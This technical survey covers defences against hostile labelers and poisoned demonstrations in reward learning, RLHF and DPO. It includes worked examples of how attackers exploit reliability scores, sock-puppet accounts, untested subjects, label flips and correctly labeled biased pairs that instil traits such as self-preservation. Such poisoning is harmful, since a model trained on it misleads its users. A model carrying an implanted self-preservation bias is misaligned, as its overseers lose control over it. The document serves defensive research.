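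Asking also takes time and money. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the learner chooses at every step between acting, which earns a reward it can't see, and paying to ask a particular teacher to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead by simulating what might follow from each choice. In one test, a system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. Over 1,000 steps, this method earned more reward than learners that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom typically failed to find the best conference.

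Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a teacher's rationality. Give every teacher the same pair of items, and let P be the share of the time a teacher prefers the worse one. Up to a scale that is the same for all teachers, the estimate is

β = ln(1/P − 1).

A teacher who picks the worse item 20% of the time gets a β of 1.39, and one who picks it 40% of the time gets 0.41. One who picks it 80% of the time would get −1.39, so the formula could be used to detect a reversed teacher. But the learner must already know which item is worse, and the framework assumes that all teachers share one set of values and have a nonnegative β.

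Teacher selection, like ILEED, is therefore a way of dealing with limited skill. It could even help a hostile teacher, who could earn a high rating by answering the calibration questions well. The learner might then consult that teacher more often than it would by chance.

### Trolls who teach a chatbot

In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, and its researchers planned to keep improving the chatbot with data from its conversations there (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). They expected some users to teach it bad behaviour on purpose, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had done.

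A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), examines how to learn from users' labels whether a message is safe or offensive. The messages were real, but the researchers simulated the trolls. Each experiment had only 200 training messages, with about ten labels from each user, and half the users were trolls. The standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Other types chose labels at random, always chose "safe" or always chose "unsafe". The "gaslight" troll supplied only subtly offensive messages, without obvious swear words, and marked them all safe.

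Ju and colleagues compared filters that assess each label separately with filters that assess all of a user's labels together. The per-example filter trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels in the rest and removes any label that differs from the prediction. The per-user filter makes the same predictions but removes all of a user's data if too many of their labels differ. A combined filter removes all data from the worst users, then removes the remaining suspicious labels individually. The table gives the error rate on clean test messages, weighting the safe and unsafe classes equally, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the error rate when all the troll data is identified and removed.

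| Half of the users | No filter | Per example | Per user | Combined | Trolls known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Do the same, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
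| Supply subtle offence, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |
| Are honest, like the rest | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The combined filter raised accuracy against standard trolls from 69% to 88%. Knowing who wrote each label helped only when combined with judging each label individually. Removing users entirely did worse than the per-example filter, because standard trolls also gave some correct labels and the dataset was too small to lose them. Only 54% of the examples the combined filter removed should have been removed.

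These filters work when correct labels outnumber false ones on similar messages. Half the users were trolls, but the standard trolls' false labels made up only about 40% of the total. The condition did not hold for the gaslight trolls, because the training data contained no honest labels for messages like theirs. All three filters in the table then made the results worse. The per-example filter missed 88% of the false labels, and the other two missed 37%.

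Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged which messages were bad responses, and a score that also used the user's other messages identified the bad ones better than a score based on each message alone. The test only measured how well the scores detected bad messages, so it provides little evidence about detecting people who label good messages falsely.

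### When most of the labelers are trolls

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) points out that filters based on agreement fail if trolls outnumber honest users and agree with each other. Its alternative borrows from essay grading, where several graders of varying strictness mark each essay. Several users label each message, and a statistical model called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two clusters using only these labels. For each user, the model has one probability of calling a message safe if it belongs to cluster A and another if it belongs to cluster B. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates these probabilities and each message's cluster.

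Clustering alone doesn't show which cluster contains the safe messages, so a user who calls most of cluster A's messages safe could be honest or a troll. Ilagan assumes that the larger cluster is safe, reasoning that a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time. Because this assumption is about the messages rather than the users, the method doesn't need most users to be honest.

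In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users labeled 200 messages, with five users per message. In the hardest case with consistent trolls, 90% of the users were trolls, and each gave the wrong label 95% of the time. A majority vote of five such users would be right on only about 2% of messages, but Ilagan's method was highly accurate because it in effect reversed the trolls' labels. When the same 90% labeled mostly at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote, because the users' labels contained little information.

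Ilagan did not run the earlier filters for comparison, because they took too much computing power. His method also requires more work from users, who must each provide about 20 labels, and several people must see the same message, which may be from a private conversation.

The assumption about the larger cluster can fail as well. If 30% of messages are unsafe, most of the messages in a batch of ten will be unsafe about 5% of the time. Attackers who supply the messages, as gaslight trolls do, could deliberately make most of them unsafe. The assumption also has no obvious counterpart for comparisons between answers. If the better answer appears on the left or the right at random, the two clusters should be about the same size, so the learner needs some other starting point, such as comparisons whose better answer is known or an assumption that most labelers are honest.

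### Reliability scores in preference training

Developers of language models have not always estimated how reliable their labelers are. For their 2022 report on RLHF, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few who gave very poor data. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Practice may have changed since then, but companies publish little about it.

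More recent research applies joint inference to preference training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each annotator's reliability. The reliability scores then determine how strongly each comparison changes the model during training. This improved results for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Without known answers, though, such scores depend on agreement between annotators, so they can be too low for a sincere dissenter and too high for a coordinated group.

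*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) try to improve labels before they reach the learner, by monitoring annotators and giving them incentives to work carefully. The second explains that this is hard for preferences because many comparisons have no correct answer, honest people disagree, and nobody knows exactly how label quality affects the finished model. Incentives also work better on careless labelers than on hostile ones, since someone who wants to change what the model says about a company may not mind losing a bonus.

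A fixed reliability score also assumes that a person's reliability doesn't change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions may change a rater's state and distort their labels. Deliberate changes are harder to deal with. Suppose a labeler has answered 40 of 50 test questions correctly, then starts reversing their votes. With the probabilities from the first example, it would take about 53 more test questions before the learner assigned a higher probability to reversal than to honesty. If one question in ten is a test, the labeler could reverse nearly 500 other votes in that time. A model that allowed a 1% chance of a change at every test question would reach that point after about six, because it could never assign such a high probability to anyone's honesty.

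### Attackers with a good record, and attackers with none

An attacker who lies only about certain topics can gain influence from a reliability score. Suppose a labeler judges 95 of 100 pairs correctly but picks the worse answer in the five that concern a certain company. A model with one error rate per person weights each vote by the log-odds that the labeler is right, which is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for this labeler. An honest but tired labeler who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39. On a pair about the company, the attacker's false vote outweighs two such honest votes, which add up to 2.77. With equal weights, the two honest labelers would have won.

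Giving each labeler a separate type for each subject would help, much as ILEED gives each demonstrator a separate level of expertise in each state, but the learner would need evidence about each labeler on each subject. If a labeler has a one in a thousand chance of being reversed on any given subject and gets all five test questions about the company wrong, the probability that they are reversed on that subject is still only about 51%. With 1,000 labelers and 50 subjects, about 16 records this bad would come from hostile labelers and another 16 from honest ones who were unlucky. The learner would also have to divide the questions into the right subjects beforehand and have trusted answers, or an honest majority, on each. An attacker who targets only a subject that the tests don't cover would still pass every check.

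New accounts pose the opposite problem, since the learner has no record of their votes and must rely on its prior. If one new account in ten is reversed, a first vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Its weight is ln(0.74 / 0.26), about 1.05, which is three quarters of the weight of a labeler who has proved honest. Someone who opens a new account for every vote never builds up a bad record, so each of their votes gets that weight.

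Joint inference also treats the accounts' types as independent. If ten new accounts all vote for B, the learner multiplies their evidence and gets odds of about 35,000 to 1 in favour of B. If the learner were told that one person controlled all ten, it would estimate one type instead of ten, and the odds would be only about 9 to 1.

The learner could remove this advantage with a prior that half of all new accounts are reversed. A new account's votes would then have no weight until it had answered some test questions, even if it was honest. Three correct answers would raise the probability that an account is honest from 50% to 98%, but an attacker can also give three correct answers before starting to lie.

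## Limiting the influence of any single datum

A learner doesn't have to decide which accounts are honest if it can limit how far any one datum moves the result. The simplest way is to use the median instead of the average. Suppose nine labelers score an answer from 0 to 100, and honest scores average 60 and lie between 55 and 65. One hostile score of 0 lowers the average by almost 7 points, but the median stays between 55 and 65 even if four of the nine labelers are hostile. On a scale with no limits, one false score could move the average by any amount. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of corrupted data beyond which its result can be driven arbitrarily far from the truth. It is zero for the average and one half for the median.

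### Median-of-means imitation

Behaviour cloning, a basic form of imitation learning, fits a policy by minimising the average of −ln π(a | s) over all demonstrated steps. An action the policy gives probability 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11. An action it gives probability one in a million adds 13.8, about as much as 130 of the first kind, so a few bizarre actions can dominate the fit.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average loss with a median of means. The learner divides the data into groups at random, computes the average loss in each group and takes the median of those averages. A hostile demonstration can spoil only the group it lands in. If 10 of 100 demonstrations are hostile, they can spoil at most 10 groups, so the learner needs at least 21 groups, of four or five demonstrations each, to keep the spoiled groups in the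 minority.

Twenty-one groups is a bare minimum. If all ten spoiled groups have very high losses, the median is the highest loss among the eleven clean groups, which may be far from typical. Liu and colleagues limit each group to at most 1/(3ε) data points, where ε is the share of data that is corrupted, so that corrupted data reach no more than a third of the groups. At ε = 10%, each group has at most three data points, which requires 34 groups. Ten spoiled groups could then raise the median no higher than about the 17th or 18th lowest of the 24 clean losses.

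Their ε is the share of steps that are corrupted, so their groups contain steps rather than whole demonstrations. At 20% corruption, the rule allows one step per group. Above one third, it allows no group size, although they define the problem for any share below one half.

Training compares two policies, the learner's and a rival. In each round, the algorithm regroups the data, computes the learner's loss minus the rival's in each group, and picks the group with the median difference. It updates both policies on that group alone, the learner's to reduce the difference and the rival to increase it. The aim is a policy that no rival beats in most groups.

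The guarantee limits how far the learned action probabilities can be from the expert's. One part of the error shrinks as the data grow, another is proportional to ε however much data there is, and a third depends on how well the training procedure solves a difficult optimisation problem.

In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 demonstrated steps and up to 20% of them corrupted, the method earned nearly as much reward as behaviour cloning did on clean data. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data, and collecting more data with the same share corrupted did not help it. But the corruption was fairly crude, since Liu and colleagues replaced the actions in randomly chosen steps with extreme or random values. They did not test a saboteur who consistently demonstrates one plausible but wrong manoeuvre, which would be harder to withstand, although their theorem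 covers that case.

### Weighting demonstrations and keeping their sound parts

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to M, the number of demonstrations the learner will trust. For any set of weights, the method finds the most random policy that matches the average features of the weighted demonstrations. It chooses the weights that make this policy least random, on the assumption that bad demonstrations add randomness.

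In a small grid world, the method gave two correct demonstrations equal weight and gave adversarial or random ones no weight. In two simple control tasks, its performance held up when a minority of demonstrations were adversarial, while ordinary cloning and two IRL methods got worse. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method did about as badly as random behaviour. Random demonstrations were easier to handle, and in the grid world the method could detect them even when they were the majority. This fits the way it chooses weights, because adversarial demonstrators who all make the same wrong turn are as orderly as honest ones, and disorder alone doesn't show which group is correct.

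Dasgupta's method, described earlier, cuts demonstrations into parts and keeps those that pass a comparison with trusted data. In LunarLander, a policy trained on clean demonstrations earns about 270 points. When an attacker had altered the first 60% of steps in 90% of the demonstrations, ordinary imitation earned −364 points and Dasgupta's method earned 269.

Most of that recovery probably came from the trusted demonstrations. Dasgupta reports 18 cases in which the attacker altered 60% or 90% of the demonstrations and the method split each one in half. In 12 of them, the method rejected both halves and the final reward was always 268.76, presumably what the trusted data produce alone. In the other six, it kept one half and earned between 261 and 277. Keeping the sound parts of altered demonstrations therefore added little in this game, though it might matter more where trusted data are too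 scarce for learning the task.

### Trimmed likelihood

For comparisons, Mandal and colleagues use the trimmed maximum likelihood mentioned earlier. The exact problem is to find the reward, and the subset containing a share 1 − ε of the votes, that together give the highest likelihood. Searching every subset would take too long, so they alternate:

1. Compute the probability of each vote under the current reward estimate.
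2. Keep the share 1 − ε of votes with the highest probabilities.
3. Refit the reward to the votes that remain.
4. Repeat until the likelihood hardly improves.

In the first section's example, honest labelers choose A over B 75% of the time, and 20% of the votes come from people who always choose B. Out of 100 votes, A gets 60 and B gets 40, so an ordinary fit gives a reward gap of 0.41 instead of the honest 1.10. Under that fit, a vote for A has probability 60% and a vote for B 40%, so the learner drops 20 of the votes for B. Refitting to the remaining 60 votes for A and 20 for B gives a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Another round gives the same result.

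The learner recovered the honest gap because it dropped the right number of votes, even though it couldn't identify which ones were hostile. All 40 votes for B look the same, so some of the 20 it dropped were probably honest. The table shows what happens if it assumes a different share of hostile votes.

| Share the learner drops | Votes left for A and B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 0.41 |
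| 10% | 60 and 30 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 60 and 20 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 60 and 10 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 60 and 0 | No upper limit |

If every vote were honest, dropping 20% of them would leave 75 against 5 and raise the gap from 1.10 to 2.71. Overestimating the share of dishonest votes therefore makes the learner far too confident in the majority's choice.

Trimming also can't correct a learner that initially favors the wrong option. When 40% of the votes are hostile, A gets 45 and B gets 55, so the votes for A look like the outliers. Dropping 40 of them leaves 5 against 55, and the gap goes from −0.20 to −2.40. With only one pair to compare, the threshold is one third with or without trimming. A real dataset has many pairs, and the learner can do better if the same features explain votes on most of them.

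### Coverage and the bounds on lost value

A good reward estimate is useful only if it leads to a good policy. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Mandal and colleagues bound the lost value, defined as how much less true reward the learned policy earns than the policy it is compared with. The bounds depend on coverage, meaning how much the dataset's comparisons reveal about the features that matter.

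Suppose a reward depends on an answer's length and politeness, but only 1% of the pairs contain answers that differ in politeness. An attacker who controls 1% of the votes could then cast every vote on those pairs. The learner would get length right but could still learn to reward rudeness.

Uniform coverage rules this out by requiring the compared behaviours to vary by at least a certain amount, ξ, in every combination of features. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least five times the corruption share. Few datasets are likely to vary in every direction, so Mandal and colleagues also consider weaker conditions. The relative condition number, α, compares the data with a target policy, such as the best one. It is small if the data vary enough wherever the target policy's behaviour does. The generalised coverage ratio, ν, compares the data with only the target policy's average features,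 and is large if the data vary little in those features. The bound that uses ν also requires α to be finite.

In the table, H is the number of steps in each behaviour, d is the number of features, and κ grows as votes become more predictable. The bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors and assume a large dataset. The last two columns show only the part of each bound that depends on the corruption share ε.

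| Coverage | Bound on lost value | Factor at ε = 1% | Factor at ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ξ) | ε^(1−o(1)) · (H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Relative condition number (α) | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Generalised coverage ratio (ν) | νκ√ε · H²d^(3/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The o(1) term shrinks to zero as ε does, so with uniform coverage the loss is almost proportional to the corruption share when that share is tiny. But at 1% corruption, the exact factor, ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)), is nearly nine times ε and only slightly smaller than √ε.

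Without uniform coverage, several quite different rewards may fit the votes about equally well. The learner therefore collects all the rewards whose likelihood is close to that of the trimmed estimate, with a wider margin when ε is higher. It then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these rewards. To find it, the learner repeatedly calls an algorithm that learns policies from corrupted data with known rewards.

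Under the relative condition number, that other algorithm returns only a policy and its estimated value, so the learner has to find out by trial and error which way to adjust the reward. As a result, the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of ε. The learner also has to call the algorithm a number of times proportional to d⁵/ε³, which is about a hundred billion for ten features and 1% corruption, ignoring constants and the effect of H. For the last row of the table, Mandal and colleagues built an algorithm that also returns the direction of adjustment, and the number of calls grows only with 1/ε.

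These bounds describe how the loss scales and are too loose to certify a real system. With ten steps, 100 features, 1% corruption and every other constant in the last row set to 1, the bound is 10,000, but no two policies in Mandal and colleagues' model can differ in value by more than 200. The bound would be informative only if fewer than about four comparisons in a million were corrupt. They ran their simulations in a grid world and left tests on language models to later work.

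Their dataset is fixed before learning starts. For a learner that collects labels during learning, the bound from Ni and Lai described earlier includes a similar penalty, proportional to the number of flipped labels.

### An error term for every label

Trimming keeps or drops each vote entirely. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead add a separate error term δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for every label:

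P(label i) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ_i).

A large δ_i explains a strange label without any change in the reward. If error terms were free, they could explain every label and the reward would learn nothing, so the learner pays a penalty of λ · |δ_i| for each one. This type of penalty sets most of the terms to exactly zero. For a given reward, the best value is

δ_i = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0}.

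With error terms, the formula caps each label's pull on the reward gap at λ. In an ordinary fit, the pull is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label, so a label with a probability near 0 has a pull close to 1. For the 60 votes against 40 above, λ = 0.5 gives a gap of 0.69, λ = 0.375 gives the honest value of 1.10, and λ = 0.3 gives 1.39. The learner no longer has to state a corruption share, but choosing λ involves much the same guess.

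Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most proportional to (4s + C · m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m is the number of state-action pairs, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The error approaches zero as n grows if s grows more slowly than n. If s is always 5% of n, the bound never falls below a fixed level.

The theorem shows that a small number of bounded errors does little harm, but it does not show how much the error terms help. It sets the penalty at 1 per label in the units used above, and at that level the best value of every error term is zero. The estimate is then the same as an ordinary fit with a limit on the size of the rewards.

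The experiments are better evidence for that. Bukharin and colleagues corrupted preference labels for three simulated robots in three ways: errors concentrated on close calls, judgments that gave too much weight to recent events, and flips of the clearest comparisons. Their method did better than standard reward learning on every task with every kind of error. A version for DPO also did better than ordinary DPO when they trained Llama-2-7B on dialogue and summarisation, as judged by Claude 3. It did better even without added errors, which they take as a sign that both datasets already contained some wrong labels. Flips of the clearest comparisons most resemble an attack, but they also stand out most from the other votes, and none of the corruption promoted a particular answer.

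### Trim-K for DPO

An attacker could choose false labels that don't stand out, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* filters pairs by how much harm a flipped label could do rather than by how well the label fits. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount that the learner can compute in advance, as explained earlier. The Trim-K rule drops the K pairs with the largest shifts and trains on the rest. The dropped pairs are those whose answers differ most, and the size of the shift doesn't depend on whether the recorded label is true. K should be at least the number of labels that the attacker may have flipped.

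The paper compares the gradient after the attack and trimming with the gradient on the full, clean dataset, and splits the difference into two parts. Trimming causes a bias even if every label is honest, because the dropped pairs may have contained information that the others lack. The surviving attack is the effect of false labels on pairs that the learner kept. If the dataset has N pairs and s(j) is the j-th largest shift, then

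trimming bias ≤ [K · s(K+1) + s(1) + … + s(K)] / N,

surviving attack ≤ K · s(K+1) / (N − K).

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and K = 50, the largest 50 shifts average 0.15, and the next largest is 0.10. After trimming, the surviving attack can move the gradient by at most about 0.005, whereas 50 flips could move it by up to 0.0075 without any defence. But the limit on the trimming bias is 0.0125, so the guarantee for the defended learner is weaker than for the undefended one. This is true for any dataset, because the limit on the trimming bias includes the entire limit on an undefended attack. Trimming can still help if the dropped pairs show similar preferences to the rest, since the actual bias is then far below its limit. The paper acknowledges that its bounds don't rank the methods.

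Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K lower weights, with the lowest going to the pairs where a flip could do the most harm. Both versions can also penalize moving the policy's parameters away from the starting model's.

In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, which they call a severe stress test, and trained policies on the result. The table shows each policy's KL divergence from one trained by DPO on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers, so lower is better. In the targeted attack, the flips pushed the policy towards parameters the attacker chose. The last two rows show earlier methods, one a correction that assumes random flips and the other WDPO, a version of DPO for data whose makeup may shift.

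| Defence | Random flips | Flips on the top K pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Random-flip correction | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it drops, but it did worse than no defence against the targeted attack. That attacker chose flips by which direction they moved training, not by how far, so only 42% of the flipped pairs were in the top K. Trimming therefore also removed many honest, informative pairs. Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped a great deal, though most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the trimming, and WDPO did better still. But the penalty moved the policy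 0.069 away from the clean one even when there was no attack.

The ranking helped under both the top-K and the targeted attacks, where dropping the same number of pairs at random and keeping the penalty gave worse results. With clean data or random flips, dropping pairs at random was slightly better.

### When the assumed share is wrong

The Trim-K guarantee applies only if K is at least the number of flips, but if K is too large, the learner discards honest data unnecessarily. On clean data, dropping 48,000 of the 160,000 pairs moved the policy 0.018 from the clean policy, and Soft-Trim-K with the same K moved it 0.007.

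The researchers also ran a targeted attack on 20% of the labels in 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, and varied K from 0 to 32% of the pairs. Without the penalty, a larger K generally made the result worse, even when K was no higher than the true 20%. With the penalty, the result was better than undefended DPO at every K and usually improved a little as K grew. When they chose K by picking the policy closest to the clean one, the choice for plain trimming was usually zero. Across all the methods, only 15 of the 36 choices were at or above the true share. The K that works best is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are adversarial, and a real developer would have no clean policy to compare against.

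When only 5% of labels were flipped, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. A developer who expects few hostile labels may therefore do more harm by defending against them than by ignoring them.

The other methods in this section need a similar guess. Median-of-means needs ε to set the group size, and the method from Hussein and colleagues needs M. A developer with some trusted comparisons could try several settings and keep the one that best predicts them, as long as the comparisons cover the subjects an attacker might choose.

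### Rare honest views

A method that limits the influence of rare data also limits the influence of rare honest opinions. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether answers should use tables. 950 see the page and prefer tables 90% of the time, while the other 50 use screen readers and always vote against tables. The total is 855 to 145, a log-odds gap of 1.77 in favour of tables. If the learner trims 5% of the votes by dropping 50 votes against tables, the total becomes 855 to 95 and the gap rises to 2.20, the same as if nobody with a screen reader had voted.

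The votes look like outliers because the reward model has no feature for whether a voter uses a screen reader. With that feature, it could learn a separate preference for each group and fit both sets of votes. Trim-K might treat these votes differently, since it drops pairs with very different answers regardless of how people voted. But a rare kind of comparison may involve unusually different answers, in which case Trim-K would drop the honest votes about it too.

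Taking the median loss across groups of demonstrations can also hide a policy's failures on rare behavior. Suppose 100 demonstrations are split into 21 groups, and three of the demonstrations include an emergency stop. Those three can affect at most three groups, so a policy that never makes an emergency stop can still have a normal median loss. Ordinary behavioral cloning would give the three demonstrations some weight, and more if the policy assigned the stop a very low probability. If emergencies matter, the developer has to collect more examples of them or keep them in a separate dataset.

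### Corruption that fits the model

Trimmed likelihood and error terms both target labels that the reward model fits poorly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a model can pick up an unwanted bias from labels that it fits well, even when every judge is honest.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to link answer quality with a keyword. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model was supposed to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor answer that didn't mention it the rest of the time. They then sampled answers from this model and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it chose the answer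 without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content.

A reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of pairs with similar content. After RLHF or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues also linked quality to nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a tendency towards self-preservation. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased all nine.

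Hahm and colleagues didn't test trimming, but it would probably not have helped. The votes for answers with the keyword fit the reward model well, so trimming would keep them. The few pairs in which the better answer lacked the keyword would fit badly, and trimming might drop them first, even though they are the best evidence that people value quality rather than the keyword. They did test three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. With one of them, WARM, almost every answer ended up containing the keyword. With the other two, only 59% and 67% of answers did, but answer quality improved much less.

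In these experiments the model being trained wrote the answers, but a hostile contributor to a public dataset could do the same thing by uploading correctly labeled pairs in which the better answer always praises a certain company. In one test, Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. When 5% of the pairs had the keyword only in the preferred answer, the resulting reward model amplified the keyword about as much as one trained on the original biased dataset. It is still unknown whether a link this harmful arises in ordinary training without anyone creating it.

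When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the keyword about equally good, the bias did not grow. So a developer who suspected a keyword could rewrite good answers to remove it and collect votes on the new pairs. But the developer has to know which feature to vary, and an attacker can choose one that nobody has thought to check.

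## Combining many people's judgments when some are Byzantine

Limiting the influence of each judgment does little against someone who submits thousands. If the data records who supplied each judgment, a learner can limit each person's influence instead, so this section gives hostile shares as fractions of people rather than of judgments.

The term "Byzantine", for sources that may do anything, comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In it, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that he first made the generals Albanian, thinking few Albanians would be around to object, but changed this after a colleague reminded him that Albanians also lived outside Albania.

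In the Byzantine generals problem, the generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third are traitors, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) gives an algorithm with the same limit for voters who must agree on a ranking without a central vote counter. A developer who collects all the votes in one place receives only one version of each, so can in principle tolerate any hostile share below one half.

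### Seven scores, two of them hostile

Suppose seven people score an answer from 0 to 100. Five are honest and report 50, 58, 60, 61 and 71, which average 60. The other two are hostile and report whatever they like. The learner can combine the scores using the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which here drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the other three.

| The two hostile scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
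|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 42.9 | 58 | 56 |
| 50 and 50 | 57.1 | 58 | 56 |
| 100 and 100 | 71.4 | 61 | 64 |

Two zeros lower the mean by 17 points, but the median by only 2 and the trimmed mean by 4. The median and this trimmed mean always stay within the range of the honest scores.

Two attackers who report 50 harm the median and the trimmed mean exactly as much as two who report 0, and they are much harder to notice. When they report 50, the plain mean is slightly closer to 60 than the trimmed mean is. The trimmed mean also requires guessing the number of attackers. If a third person reported 0, trimming would leave one zero in the average, but the median would still be an honest score.

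### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Ranking many items from comparisons is harder, because each vote concerns two items and nobody compares every pair. The standard spectral method, Rank Centrality, turns the votes into a random walk. A walker at one item picks another at random and moves there with probability equal to the share of voters who preferred the new item. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there, which is higher for items that win often. With two items, if 75% of voters prefer A, the walker spends 75% of the time at A. The scores are in the ratio 3 to 1, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of ln 3.

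If 20% of the voters always choose the worse item, A's share falls to 60%, as in the first section's example, and collecting more votes doesn't raise it. Datar and colleagues prove that for some sets of true scores, such voters keep Rank Centrality's error above a fixed level however many items there are. A method that ignored the votes and always gave the same scores would also have an error above a fixed level for some sets of true scores.

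Their remedy, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, removes suspicious voters before starting the walk:

1. For each item, draw k voters at random and ask each of them to compare it with the same d other items.
2. Give each of the d comparisons a plus or a minus sign. A voter's total is the number of times they chose the item in the plus comparisons, minus the number of times they chose it in the minus comparisons.
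3. Find the median of the k totals and mark every voter whose total is far from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible pattern of signs.
5. If the number of marked voters on any pattern reaches a set limit, discard those voters' judgments of this item.
6. Run Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

The sign patterns detect attackers whose lies cancel out. Suppose an item is about as good as the 20 others it is compared with, so an honest voter chooses it about 10 times. An attacker who chooses it in the first 10 comparisons and rejects it in the last 10 gives it the same number of wins. But if each win counts as +1 in the first 10 comparisons and −1 in the last 10, the attacker's total is 10, while honest voters' totals vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

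With about a million patterns to check, some honest voters will deviate on one by chance. The algorithm therefore acts only when many voters deviate on the same pattern. It can keep a few deviating voters because they can't move the scores much, and their other votes may be useful.

The method works for any hostile share below one half because it compares voters with a median. If most of the k voters are honest, attackers can't move the median total on any pattern outside the range of honest totals. At one half or above, no method can work, by the symmetry argument given earlier.

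A hostile share close to one half makes the method expensive, however. The guarantee requires k to be at least 18d/ε², where the hostile share is at most (1 − ε)/2 and d is the largest number of comparisons for any item. With 20 comparisons per item, that is about 560 voters per item if 10% are hostile, 9,000 if 40% are, and 900,000 if 49% are. The bound on the error, measured relative to the size of the true scores, is

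480 · b^(5/2) · max(d_max / k, √(log k / d_min)),

where b is the ratio of the highest true score to the lowest, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of comparisons per item. The bound shrinks towards zero as both the comparisons per item and the voters per comparison grow. At ordinary sizes it is useless. With 20 comparisons and 9,000 voters per item, it is over 300 even if all the items are equally good, and an error of 1 is already as large as the scores themselves.

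The method's running time doubles with each extra comparison per item, because the number of sign patterns doubles. A faster variant splits an item's comparisons into small groups and checks the patterns within each group separately. With 1,000 items and 60 comparisons each, the original method would check about a billion billion patterns per item, while the variant would check six groups of about 1,000 patterns. The variant's running time grows only with the square of the number of items. Its guarantee still covers any Byzantine share below one half, but the slowest-shrinking factor in its error bound falls only from 0.53 for a thousand items to 0.44 for a million.

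Datar and colleagues had to loosen the theoretical thresholds for their experiments, because the fast variant would otherwise never remove anyone unless there were more than 10^21 items. They simulated four kinds of attack with 200 items and 100 voters per pair. When about 30% of voters always chose the worse item, Rank Centrality's ranking was hardly better than random. The fast variant did worst when all the hostile voters followed one arbitrary ranking, but even then its error was about half that of Rank Centrality.

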